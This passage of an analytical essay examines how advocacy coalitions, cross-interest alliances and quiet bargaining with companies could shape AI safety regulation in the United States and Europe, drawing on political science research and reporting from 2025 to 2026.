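Researchers have applied the framework many times. *Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) examined 80 applications from nearly 20 years, and *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued another 161 from 2007 to 2014, by first authors from 25 countries. Drawing on the 2009 review, Weible and Nohrstedt report that policy subsystems regularly contain between one and five coalitions, and that learning within a coalition tends to reinforce its members' existing beliefs.

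*Policy Change* (2017) is a narrower review of how the framework explains policy change, covering 148 policy processes in 67 journal articles. The counts below come from Knowt's study notes on the review, also titled *Policy Change*. Policy changed in 131 of the 148 cases.

| Path | Changes in which it appeared | Share of the 131 | Changes in which it was the only path |
|---|---|---|---|
| External event | 78 | 60% | 20 |
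| Learning | 73 | 56% | 16 |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 | 31% | 13 |
| Imposed by a higher jurisdiction | 20 | 15% | 2 |
| Internal event | 13 | 10% | 1 |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 71 changes involved several paths. Eight involved none.

These figures count against the original hypothesis, since 10 of the 28 changes that the articles identified as major had no external event. They are much less useful for judging how often shocks fail, because only 17 cases ended without any change.

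A weaker coalition mobilised in 81 of the 131 changes, making this the most common of the other factors. This fits the idea that somebody has to exploit an opening, though there is no similar count for failed campaigns. Researchers identified a hurting stalemate in only 12 of the 41 changes that involved negotiation, fewer than the theory suggests.

The small number of internal events may only reflect how rare serious accidents are within one policy area, so it doesn't show that an AI accident would fail to bring regulation. The sample also has little to do with AI, since 54 of the changes concerned environment and energy and only 4 concerned science and technology.

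Critics doubt that so many applications test the framework much. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues, in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change*, write that most studies of policy change describe a single case and confirm one or more of the four paths. Dowding (2018), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, argues more harshly that most of the hypotheses are relatively trivial, yet have little empirical confirmation. This criticism seems fair to the reworded hypothesis about the four paths, but less fair to the one about coalitions in power, which does rule out some outcomes.

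### From statements to clusters

To apply this to AI, researchers first have to find the coalitions. One common method, discourse network analysis, is to collect public statements, record which organisations agreed or disagreed with each claim, and link organisations that took the same side. In this invented example, a plus means agreement, a minus means disagreement, and a blank means no statement.

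| | AI could cause a catastrophe | Government should test models | Congress should override state AI laws | Companies should test their own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | + | + | − | − |
| Consumer union | | + | − | − |
| Developers' association | + | − | + | + |
| Investment fund | − | − | + | + |

The weight of a link is the number of claims on which two organisations take the same side. The safety institute and the consumer union agree about government testing, state laws and company testing, so their link has a weight of 3. The link between the developers' association and the investment fund also has a weight of 3. The only other link, between the safety institute and the developers' association, has a weight of 1 because they agree only that AI could cause a catastrophe. If the analyst ignores links with a weight below 2, two clusters remain.

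Analysts can also subtract disagreements from agreements. The safety institute and the developers' association agree on one claim and disagree on three, so their score is 1 − 3 = −2. This puts them on opposite sides even though both fear catastrophe.

The choice of claims affects the result. If the analyst had recorded only the claim about catastrophe, the safety institute and the developers' association would have formed a cluster, the investment fund would have stood alone, and the consumer union would not have appeared.

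Organisations need to do more than make similar statements to form an advocacy coalition, since two organisations may make the same claims for years without ever speaking to each other. Satoh, Gronow and Ylä-Anttila (2023) point out in *The Advocacy Coalition Index* that earlier research defined and measured coalitions inconsistently.

### Two coalitions or six

The simplest account of American AI politics covers the Biden years and describes two coalitions. "Innovation regulationists" wanted minimal regulation and "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The account is based on a comparison of the two sides' beliefs, resources and strategies, and it attributes the lack of binding federal rules to the innovation side's greater influence.

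Kate Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counts six factions. The edition of November 2026 draws on campaign finance records, election results and press reports. The six are:

- The Tech Right expects AI to bring abundance, thinks that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and wants one federal law to override the states.
- AI Safety thinks that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for frontier developers now.
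- AI Populists see the problem as who controls AI, not the technology itself, and want Democrats to stand up to the industry.
- MAGA Populists are voters on the right who have turned against data centres and distrust large technology companies.
- AI Ethics has influence on policy but spent nothing on the elections.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

The two maps differ partly in how much detail they show. Gage uses a campaign-finance tracker that sorts political groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", but objects that these labels hide the factions. AI Safety and AI Populists both count as "pro-safety", although the first fears what AI might do and the second fears the people who own it. The two-sided map may be enough to predict a vote on a single bill, but the six-faction map is more useful for predicting who will leave a coalition when the bill changes.

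Alignments also vary by issue. AI Populists and MAGA Populists belong to rival political camps but side with each other against the Tech Right on data centres. The Daily Signal describes conservatives as divided over the White House's March 2026 AI framework, with one group seeking the strongest possible protections for children and the other seeking minimal restrictions on innovation. If Gage's factions are advocacy coalitions, they should still be recognisable in the 2030s. For now, the guide is better evidence of what people believe and whom they fund than of lasting coordination.

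European evidence also makes it hard to describe the conflict as industry against everyone else. *What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, analysed submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI and found clusters of belief that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. American companies are also divided, since Anthropic funds the AI Safety side while OpenAI's president funds the Tech Right.

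Lake then compared the submissions with the AI Act the EU adopted in 2024. Beliefs about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were more visible in the law than broad ethical or strategic claims. This suggests that campaigners' beliefs are of limited use without people who can turn them into enforceable duties. The thesis cannot show that any group caused the result, because it compares opinions at one moment with a law passed four years later. Lake also does not assume that organisations in the same cluster worked together.

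In Germany, most political actors treated AI as innovation policy, while consumer protection and labour received less attention. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) found this in *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, which applied discourse network analysis to 6,421 statements from parliamentary debates, government consultations and quality newspapers. A coalition for strong safety law would first have had to shift the debate from innovation to safety.

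*The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) applies the same method to Chinese news media from 2013 to 2023. Technology companies and other non-governmental groups helped shape the national AI plan of 2017, which mainly concerned economic development. As central and local governments became more involved, the dominant coalition's policy core beliefs shifted from upgrading domestic industry to leading global AI governance in competition with the United States.

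That is a quick change for beliefs that should move slowly. People may have changed their minds, or officials with different beliefs may have joined the coalition. News reports also may not reliably show disagreement in a country that censors its press.

### Catastrophic risks and present harms

People who want AI regulation have long quarreled among themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also wanted to limit the damage AI does to society attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative risks rather than the harm the industry was already causing.

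*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the accusations. Critics called the catastrophic-risk camp elitist and driven by a flawed ideology, and complained that it was diverting money and attention from people AI was already hurting. Members of that camp replied that their critics dismissed the danger without sound arguments and used insults such as "pseudo-religious". Much of this looks like the devil shift, although some of the complaints may have been justified.

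Bristow and colleagues trace many of these disputes to different estimates of how likely people are to lose control of AI. The two camps also differ in their values. One prioritizes the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other prioritizes people who are already the most burdened. But both think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

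The camps disagree about how serious the catastrophic risks are, but largely agree about whether companies can be left to police themselves. Both are policy core beliefs in the framework's terms. Whether the camps form one coalition or two depends on which belief the analyst considers more important and on whether the camps work together.

The division may have narrowed, since Consumer Reports signed the September 2026 letter on catastrophic and existential risks. But one letter is weak evidence about the researchers who attacked the pause proposal in 2023, and Gage still lists AI Safety and AI Ethics as separate factions.

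### A field younger than its theory requires

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith wanted a decade of evidence, and ChatGPT is only four years old. AI may be too new to have stable coalitions.

Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), who use the framework, reply in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* that new issues produce "nascent" policy subsystems, which behave differently from mature ones. The signs of a nascent subsystem are a new issue or a new way of seeing an old one, little or no existing policy, and uncertainty about which level of government should act. Beliefs are still fluid, so people may form "coalitions of convenience" with whoever is useful at the time. Maturity is a matter of degree and does not depend only on age.

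Ingold and colleagues tested this with surveys on fracking, food waste and antibiotic resistance in Switzerland. They asked between 22 and 47 organisations per issue about their priorities, preferred policies and working partners. Organisations that shared policy core beliefs often disagreed about what to do. On food waste, one group of 15 organisations had 17 percent of the possible working ties among its own members, but 25 percent of those with organisations in the other group. The share within the group should have been higher if shared core beliefs determined who worked together.

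By these criteria, American AI policy is partly mature. Three states have passed frontier safety laws, but the dispute over preemption shows that the country has not settled whether the states or the federal government should be in charge. In Germany, Lemke and Trein found that the AI debate was converging across venues, which they took as a sign that a policy subsystem was forming.

This reply defends the framework but makes it less useful for the next few years. If policy core beliefs organise a field only once it has matured, they may not yet explain which AI bills pass. The coalitions also may not become clearer with time. Wesche and colleagues cite research on energy policy in which the sides were easy to identify early on but harder to tell apart later, as people stopped arguing about whether to change the energy system and started arguing about how.

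Even in mature fields, shared belief may not be all that holds a coalition together. David Blair, a political scientist, notes that some researchers want the framework to recognise self-interest as a reason for joining. He asks whether believers and people with something to gain can form a single advocacy coalition, and whether such a coalition can achieve major policy change.

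## Third view: groups with different interests must join forces

On the third view, allies don't need the same reasons for supporting a bill, so it matters less whether believers and people with something to gain can form one advocacy coalition. Advocates of cross-interest alliances argue that no group worried about AI can beat the industry alone. In the spring of 2026, the progressive organiser Alexander McCoy wrote in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, that AI safety could never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion unless it was "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together".

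### Why breadth might win votes

Legislators can see from a broad alliance that an issue matters to different groups of their voters. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that her union could have pushed for child safety alone, but would have put limited pressure on lawmakers. Lawmakers would be nervous if it joined other unions, religious organisations and allies from the other party, she said in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026).

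A coalition represents more voters when its groups share fewer members. Three organisations with 10,000 members each represent 30,000 voters if nobody belongs to more than one, but only 10,000 if they all have the same members. A teachers' union and an evangelical church probably share fewer members than two AI safety groups do. Groups that usually fight each other also risk annoying their own members by appearing together, so a joint demand suggests that they care about it. If they only sign a letter, though, this is weak evidence that they care.

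A broad coalition also gives campaigners access to both parties. They need it in the US Senate, where most bills require 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that in July 2025 all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat in opposing a federal ban on state AI regulation. But blocking a measure is easier than passing one, and the ban was soon back on the agenda.

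A third argument is that insiders can draft a testing requirement but have few voters to defend it, while mass organisations can supply that support. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and with parts of the EU's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay the act. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. Banning the trade took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, and abolishing slavery took about three decades more. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years would find that far too slow.

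Finally, a broad alliance is harder to dismiss as the tool of one interest. AI safety is vulnerable to this charge because much of its early money and talent came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Opponents portray safety campaigns as a project of the movement's wealthy donors. That would be harder to say of a teachers' union, which has its own members and income.

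### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, presents the best-known theory of alliances between unlike groups. Its example is the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

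In a second article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that social regulation lasts only if both kinds of supporter want it. Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. The Baptists also watch for violations, which gives the bootleggers free protection for their market.

The two groups want the same law but different results. Bootleggers support a ban on Sunday sales, but they would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, which Baptists might welcome. Commercial partners therefore care most about the details of a law. The 1977 Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly devices that clean the smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Eastern producers of dirty coal did too, because the rule took away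 the advantage their western rivals had from selling cleaner coal.

Yandle sees the same pairing in medicine, where consumer groups that favour cautious approval of new drugs help the large companies whose drugs are already on sale. Requiring approval before AI models are released could appeal to established developers for the same reason. Safety groups would then have a powerful partner, but that partner would have an interest in rules that are expensive for newcomers, whether or not those rules catch dangerous models.

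An alliance between Baptists and bootleggers is stable as long as both benefit from the rule. Suppose a bootlegger earns an extra $400 each Sunday because the law keeps bars closed, and gives $50 of it to friendly politicians, which leaves him $350 better off. Then a new road lets his customers drive to an open bar in the next county, and his extra earnings fall to $30. He stops paying the politicians, and the Baptists have to defend the law without his money.

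Yandle lists new technology, population shifts, changes in costs and new information as reasons a partner might leave a coalition. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, lost interest in the regulation that protected it once microwave, computer and satellite technology had created more profitable businesses that the same regulation barred it from entering. In 1998 Shell left an industry group that opposed the Kyoto climate treaty. Shell was promoting natural gas, which would benefit if the treaty made coal more expensive. The moral partner can leave too, for example if consumers find that a rule does them more harm than good.

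Costs and market positions in AI change within months, so commercial partners may be less dependable than they were in coal or liquor. A developer might support mandatory audits while it leads the market and oppose them once it falls behind.

Yandle chose cases that fit his theory, so they can't show how often such pairs win. Measuring that would take a statistical comparison with narrower alliances. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the 1983 article also leaves out voters. Advocates of a mass AI movement are counting on voters above all. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a former official's account, adds that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically between administrations. This favours a broad alliance, which could emphasise protecting children under one president and national security under another.

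### One sentence, then 33 principles

The Future of Life Institute has tried twice to unite such groups around AI. On October 22, 2025, it released the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably.

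Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Bannon among the other signatories, and the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. Elmore described the same effect as part of the appeal of a "warning shot", but a statement can have this effect without a disaster.

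The signatories had different reasons for signing, as the institute's press release shows (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, considered superintelligence immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and serves advertisements. They also differed about what they had signed. The release announced a prohibition, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Read literally, the sentence they signed is stricter than any rung on the ladder because it would stop development, but it leaves out who would enforce the prohibition or decide when to lift it.

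The second attempt began in January 2026, when the institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. According to Nguyen, they included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives, and nobody knew who else was coming until they arrived. The organisers chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the institute said that the companies' views had come to dominate other events. In Yandle's terms, the organisers gathered the Baptists and kept out the richest potential bootleggers, although the unions had jobs to protect.

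The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on March 4. Even the least popular of its 33 principles had the approval of 94 percent of those present. Several go well beyond what American states have enacted:

| Demand | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|
| Testing of chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts | Mandatory testing |
| Independent review, with power to prohibit, before development of highly autonomous AI that may be hard to control | Stricter than approval before release |
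| An off-switch for powerful AI | Close to a halt power, but in the hands of the system's operators |
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Above the top rung |

Other principles cover personal data, labels for AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The declaration does not name a bill or an agency, or specify how powerful a system must be before the rules apply.

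908 people and 313 organisations have signed. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed, so the industry was excluded more from the drafting than from the signing.

A signature can also mean only partial agreement. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, supported "the spirit" of the principles and affirmed their five headings, then added eight labour demands of its own. The organisers at first listed the whole federation as a signatory, and Nguyen's article carries a correction.

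In a poll conducted for the declaration, 80 percent of 1,004 likely voters preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI, and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The results show that the principles are popular, but not that they would change anyone's vote. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

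### An alliance that split

Humans First was a bolder experiment because it tried to unite conservatives and progressives in one organisation. Staff of the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and the center lent it money. McCoy led its left wing, and its right wing was led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes how dozens of New Yorkers from both camps met in a church hall in March to oppose the way technology companies were imposing AI on the country.

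The arrangement lasted about a month after the public launch. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as chair, and the left wing began to form a separate group. Kremer explained that activists need the trust of their own side, which is hard to keep while formally tied to the other. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* suggests that attacks from the right, including claims that effective altruists were secretly running the group, also played a significant role. (Transformer's own main funder has given the Center for AI Safety more than $10 million.)

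The attacks continued after the split. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called Humans First an "ideological patchwork", and Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported in August that conservative outlets were disavowing it. The group's breadth should have protected it from the charge of serving one interest, but it also gave opponents evidence for claiming that its conservatism was fake. Breadth probably protects only partners with their own members, money and history, and Humans First was new and had started on a loan.

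The right wing continued to ask for strong regulation on its own. In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Kremer and Bannon, urged the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That demand is on the fifth rung, but in June they got a voluntary scheme. Still, the letter suggests that left and right can make similar demands without sharing an organisation, which is all a cross-interest alliance requires.

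Humans First also turned to data centres, which the declaration does not mention. At a July protest in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people, among them Democrats, Republicans and critics of both parties. Few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. They had come to stop a local data centre, and it is unclear how many would turn out to support a law on model testing.

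### Agreement on a slogan

Some people in AI safety think such alliances hide a disagreement about the goal. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the campaign group Ekō asks people to sign as a stand against billionaires, surveillance, and rising energy and healthcare bills. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies supports the declaration because he thinks Silicon Valley and the federal government want to supplant the human person and the family. Both can endorse "keeping humans in charge" and still want quite different laws.

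The disagreement would matter most in a negotiation. Suppose congressional leaders offer strict rules on children's chatbots in exchange for preempting state laws on model testing. Parents' groups might accept because they would get the rules they wanted, but safety organisations would be left with less than before. Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a popular movement, fears that a deal like this would leave existential risk out of the final law. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm the alliance, and gave the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

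A more radical objection is that only drastic measures, such as an international pause, would do much to reduce the danger. Partners who joined over jobs or electricity prices would have little reason to accept the drawbacks of a pause unless they also came to believe in the danger. Safety advocates would then still have to convince them of it, which the alliance was supposed to make unnecessary.

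McCoy replies that the concerns have a common cause, which is that unaccountable investors and executives are concentrating power in their companies. He calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms". John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, says that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer adds that an issue at the bottom of the public's list of concerns may not reach the agenda without the help of other issues.

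Transformer's point is persuasive about the agenda, but it covers little of the bargaining that follows. McCoy's diagnosis also leaves open which law to pass. For example, Congress could weaken the owners of the largest AI companies by breaking those companies up, but still leave the resulting smaller companies free to release untested models.

Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, says the group welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers, a consultant with the research group Social Change Lab, similarly thinks the climate movement's many factions hold together because they all want to slow and reverse global heating. She suggests that AI groups meet regularly to look for a comparable goal, though she is unsure they could agree on one. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists wanted the same Sunday closing law, so they never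 had to agree about alcohol. The declaration's signatories agree on 33 principles but have not committed to a bill.

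## Fourth view: experts and companies must settle terms before the issue is prominent

Anton Leicht, who studies AI politics at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, believes a coalition as broad as the declaration's is unsuited to writing safety rules. He argues that the people who understand frontier AI, both in the companies and among their critics, should agree on precise rules while few voters are paying attention to the issue.

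### Why a movement would ask for the wrong law

Leicht starts from the premise that safety rules quickly go out of date. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) gives two examples of demands that had already become unworkable: a pause at the level of GPT-4, and duties for any model trained with more than about 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can now improve a model with extra computation after its initial training, or while it answers a question, so a fixed limit on training may miss a dangerous model.

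He argues that popular movements can't revise their demands this often, because supporters treat a change as betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind one demand, but nobody could move them on to another cause afterwards. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but people can't see the risk of an AI catastrophe fall.

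A movement that cannot measure its progress will probably drift towards ideas that attract people more easily, such as hostility to large companies. Leicht calls this "movement capture". Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that regulates AI but does little about catastrophic risk.

He also fears that organising a movement would spoil the support that already exists. Politicians court 5,000 campaigners, he writes, because they take them as a sign of what many other people think, rather than for their votes. If it turns out that safety funders recruited the 5,000, they are a much weaker sign.

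Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak credibly for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Such groups are harder to capture, and their mistakes do less damage to the reputation of safety organisations. The later split in Humans First is consistent with this advice, but one short-lived group is weak evidence.

### What attention does to a technical issue

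Leicht's *Seductive Salience* (April 2026) extended the argument from movements to public attention in general. Leicht argues that the effects of AI are hard to trace, so once voters care about AI and jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment from any cause. Policy will then depend on how angry voters are about the economy and whether politicians find AI a useful way to talk about it, and neither has much to do with how dangerous the models are.

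Leicht's example is Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because opposing AI fits its long-standing case against unchecked corporations. Safety campaigners got them to take up the issue sooner, but the result was a bill that even sympathisers defended mainly for the message it sent.

He makes an exception for large-scale redistribution to people who lose work to AI, which could never pass quietly and so needs public pressure. Public attention is also effective at defeating bills, as it was with the 2025 moratorium, because opponents don't have to agree on an alternative. Where an issue will get attention anyway, he advises preparing proposals that politicians will want to use, which fits Kingdon's account of policymaking. For instance, someone could persuade left-wing populists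 now that higher corporate taxes are better policy than a tax on AI usage, and just as popular.

Leicht thinks frontier safety is different because a rule that is nearly right can be worse than none. Strict conditions on release might lead a company to keep its strongest models for internal use. He told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, in *How AI becomes a political crisis*, that the most frightening scenarios involve models kept internal, which could be stolen or escape control.

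An example in the same interview partly counts against his argument. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 gives defenders early access to powerful models. That makes sense for software flaws, which defenders can fix before a model's release, but not for a model that can design pathogens, since nobody could stockpile a vaccine against every one. Leicht says the scheme fits poorly because Mythos, the model that alarmed officials, happened to be good at hacking. But by his account the pressure came from banks that contacted the Treasury, not from voters, so officials can evidently write an imprecise rule without public involvement.

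### A private bargain and the threat behind it

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, from the autumn of 2025, Leicht described the agreement he wanted. Companies would get federal preemption of a fairly broad range of state AI laws, and in return safety groups would get narrow but strong federal rules, with at least light testing before release or duties on the company as a whole. Talks would begin in private among the organisations with the fewest commitments to allies. The others could express mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal, much as industry had eventually accepted California's SB 53.

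He thinks companies would agree because they fear a law that would damage the industry far more. If they reject every compromise, safety advocates have good reason to stir up public anger, which could lead to such a law.

Suppose a quiet compromise would cost a developer $100 million a year and a populist law would cost it $1 billion. If the developer thinks the populist law has a 30 percent chance of passing, waiting has an expected cost of $300 million, so it should accept the compromise. If it thinks the chance is only 5 percent, the expected cost is $50 million, and it should refuse.

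This is in tension with Leicht's other suggestion, that both sides use political spending to persuade politicians not to raise the issue yet. If that worked, companies would have less to fear and less reason to compromise. He would presumably reply that attention to the issue will rise anyway. But then safety groups can expect better terms later, which gives them a reason to wait.

### Who wins when few people watch

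Research on political issues that get little public attention gives safety groups another reason to hesitate. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The rules differed greatly between the countries, but in all four the managers of large companies got the rules they preferred, often against substantial political opposition.

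Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, attributes companies' influence on issues voters ignore to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not campaign donations. When voters are indifferent, a politician gains little by mastering a technical subject. Legislators and journalists therefore rely on company managers to explain it, and managers get seats on the committees that write the rules. Once voters care, journalists have a reason to learn the details and politicians have a reason to oppose the companies.

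One of Culpepper's cases is the Peters Committee, which the Netherlands set up in 1997 to write a voluntary code for running companies well. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book, a former chief executive chaired the committee, and its members came from an association of listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange. No trade union had a seat. The committee made forty recommendations, which Dutch companies essentially ignored. Finance scholars treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that the managers achieved their main aim, which was to keep their defences against takeovers.

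An AI negotiation could end the same way, with a law that everyone involved calls a safety law but that still lets developers decide what counts as safe.

Public attention to an issue weakens business, but business can still win. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, people learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners later collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote on "fat-cat" salaries, and in 2013, 67.9 percent of Swiss voters backed the measure despite opposition from business. But *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) also describes a Swiss proposal to raise inheritance tax, which business defeated by warning that investors would leave.

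According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. This is a much larger sample than four countries, but it is weaker evidence about quiet politics because the issues that unite American business are often already prominent.

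### The tobacco comparison

Leicht anticipates this objection. He writes that AI is "not a situation where scrappy NGOs fight big tobacco". Safety advocates have money, good ideas and allies in Washington, and everyone expects public attention to increase.

Part of Culpepper's mechanism is that legislators defer to managers when nobody else understands the subject. This applies less to AI safety, which has many independent experts. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) also accepts evidence from Denmark that strong trade unions can get their way through quiet deals. So quiet deals may favour any group that is well organised and well informed.

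But Danish employers need agreements with unions to settle wages, while AI developers have no comparable need for safety organisations, except perhaps for their consent to preemption. Companies also have more access to policymakers. In 2023, they had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society groups did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by a safety advocate. Developers also hold much of the information. Leicht himself told ChinaTalk that only the labs have good data on whether AI is replacing workers or assisting them, and outsiders presumably know even less about models that companies use only internally.

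His reply therefore makes it plausible that safety groups would be included in the talks, but their bargaining power would still come mostly from what the public might do later.

### Voters and the record

Keeping an issue quiet also delays the public's say on it, which Leicht admits worries him. He argues that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and that voters can then judge them on their record. He wants to give representatives until the next presidential election.

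This would be a good answer if voters could see who had agreed to what, but under his 2025 plan some organisations would publicly object to a deal they had privately decided not to oppose. Voters would find it hard to judge that record, and by the time they tried, the federal law might already have cancelled their states' rules.

In Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper says that the public wants guardrails on AI while the elite wants to "let it rip". He now suggests that specialists design the policy, while voters' anger disciplines politicians and lets the specialists push through a proposal they already have ready, much as in Kingdon's account. That weakens Leicht's premise that precise rules need a quiet setting. Politicians may still not choose the careful draft, which is Leicht's main worry.

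### The dispute in 2026

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed something close to Leicht's bargain in a draft called the Great American AI Act. In return for preemption, it would have turned the most ambitious state safety laws into federal law and made them easier to enforce. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan.

The next month, in *The Flood*, Leicht accused these groups of staking everything on one strategy. He said they believed time was on their side and had allied with unions, child-safety groups and populists who would never trade preemption for narrow safety rules. He conceded that neither choice was unreasonable and that the draft would probably have failed anyway, but he worried that other politicians would now be afraid to propose a compromise. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal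 framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. If Bullock is right, the groups had a sound objection to the text as well as a tactical one.

Leicht's advice had changed by then. In 2025 he wanted a deal before the midterm elections, partly because he expected the chances for frontier safety law to shrink afterwards. By January, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) was advising people to prepare for a short window between the midterms and the presidential primaries. In April he recommended spending to keep the subject quiet. *The Flood* accepts that AI safety will become a mainstream concern and recommends many separate safety funds that could win over politicians of every kind. When critics call this elitist, he answers that newly rich AI employees will spend their money on politics anyway, and that the money will do less harm if spread widely.

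He told ChinaTalk before the midterms that he still doubted public attention would produce good safety law. He also said that alarm among senior officials might be enough.

One of his earlier fears looks exaggerated. In 2025 he warned that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors and OpenAI's president, could frighten members of Congress away from safety groups. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the fund had gone a quarter without new donations. Gage puts spending by the Tech Right's funds at $27.9 million, compared with $44.4 million by the AI Safety and AI Populist funds. Safety groups were better able to wait than he had expected.

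His warning about accusations of fake support has held up better. In September, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described a wave of online claims that people who warn about AI belong to a paid influence campaign, and found industry insiders and political groups spreading them. But the targets included former AI company employees as well as organisations, so avoiding a mass movement would not have protected everyone.

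Drafting bills privately also carries risks. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill Anthropic had circulated privately became public in October and put the company on the defensive. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026), by themayadecline, who ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, cites the "milquetoast" bill as evidence that business comes first even at Anthropic. It argues that any rule that greatly reduces existential risk will also reduce profits, so advocates should raise the issue's salience and treat it as a fight against corporate power. This argument seriously challenges the idea of settling terms with companies, but it doesn't show that a company would reject a moderate rule if accepting it would avoid a harsher one.

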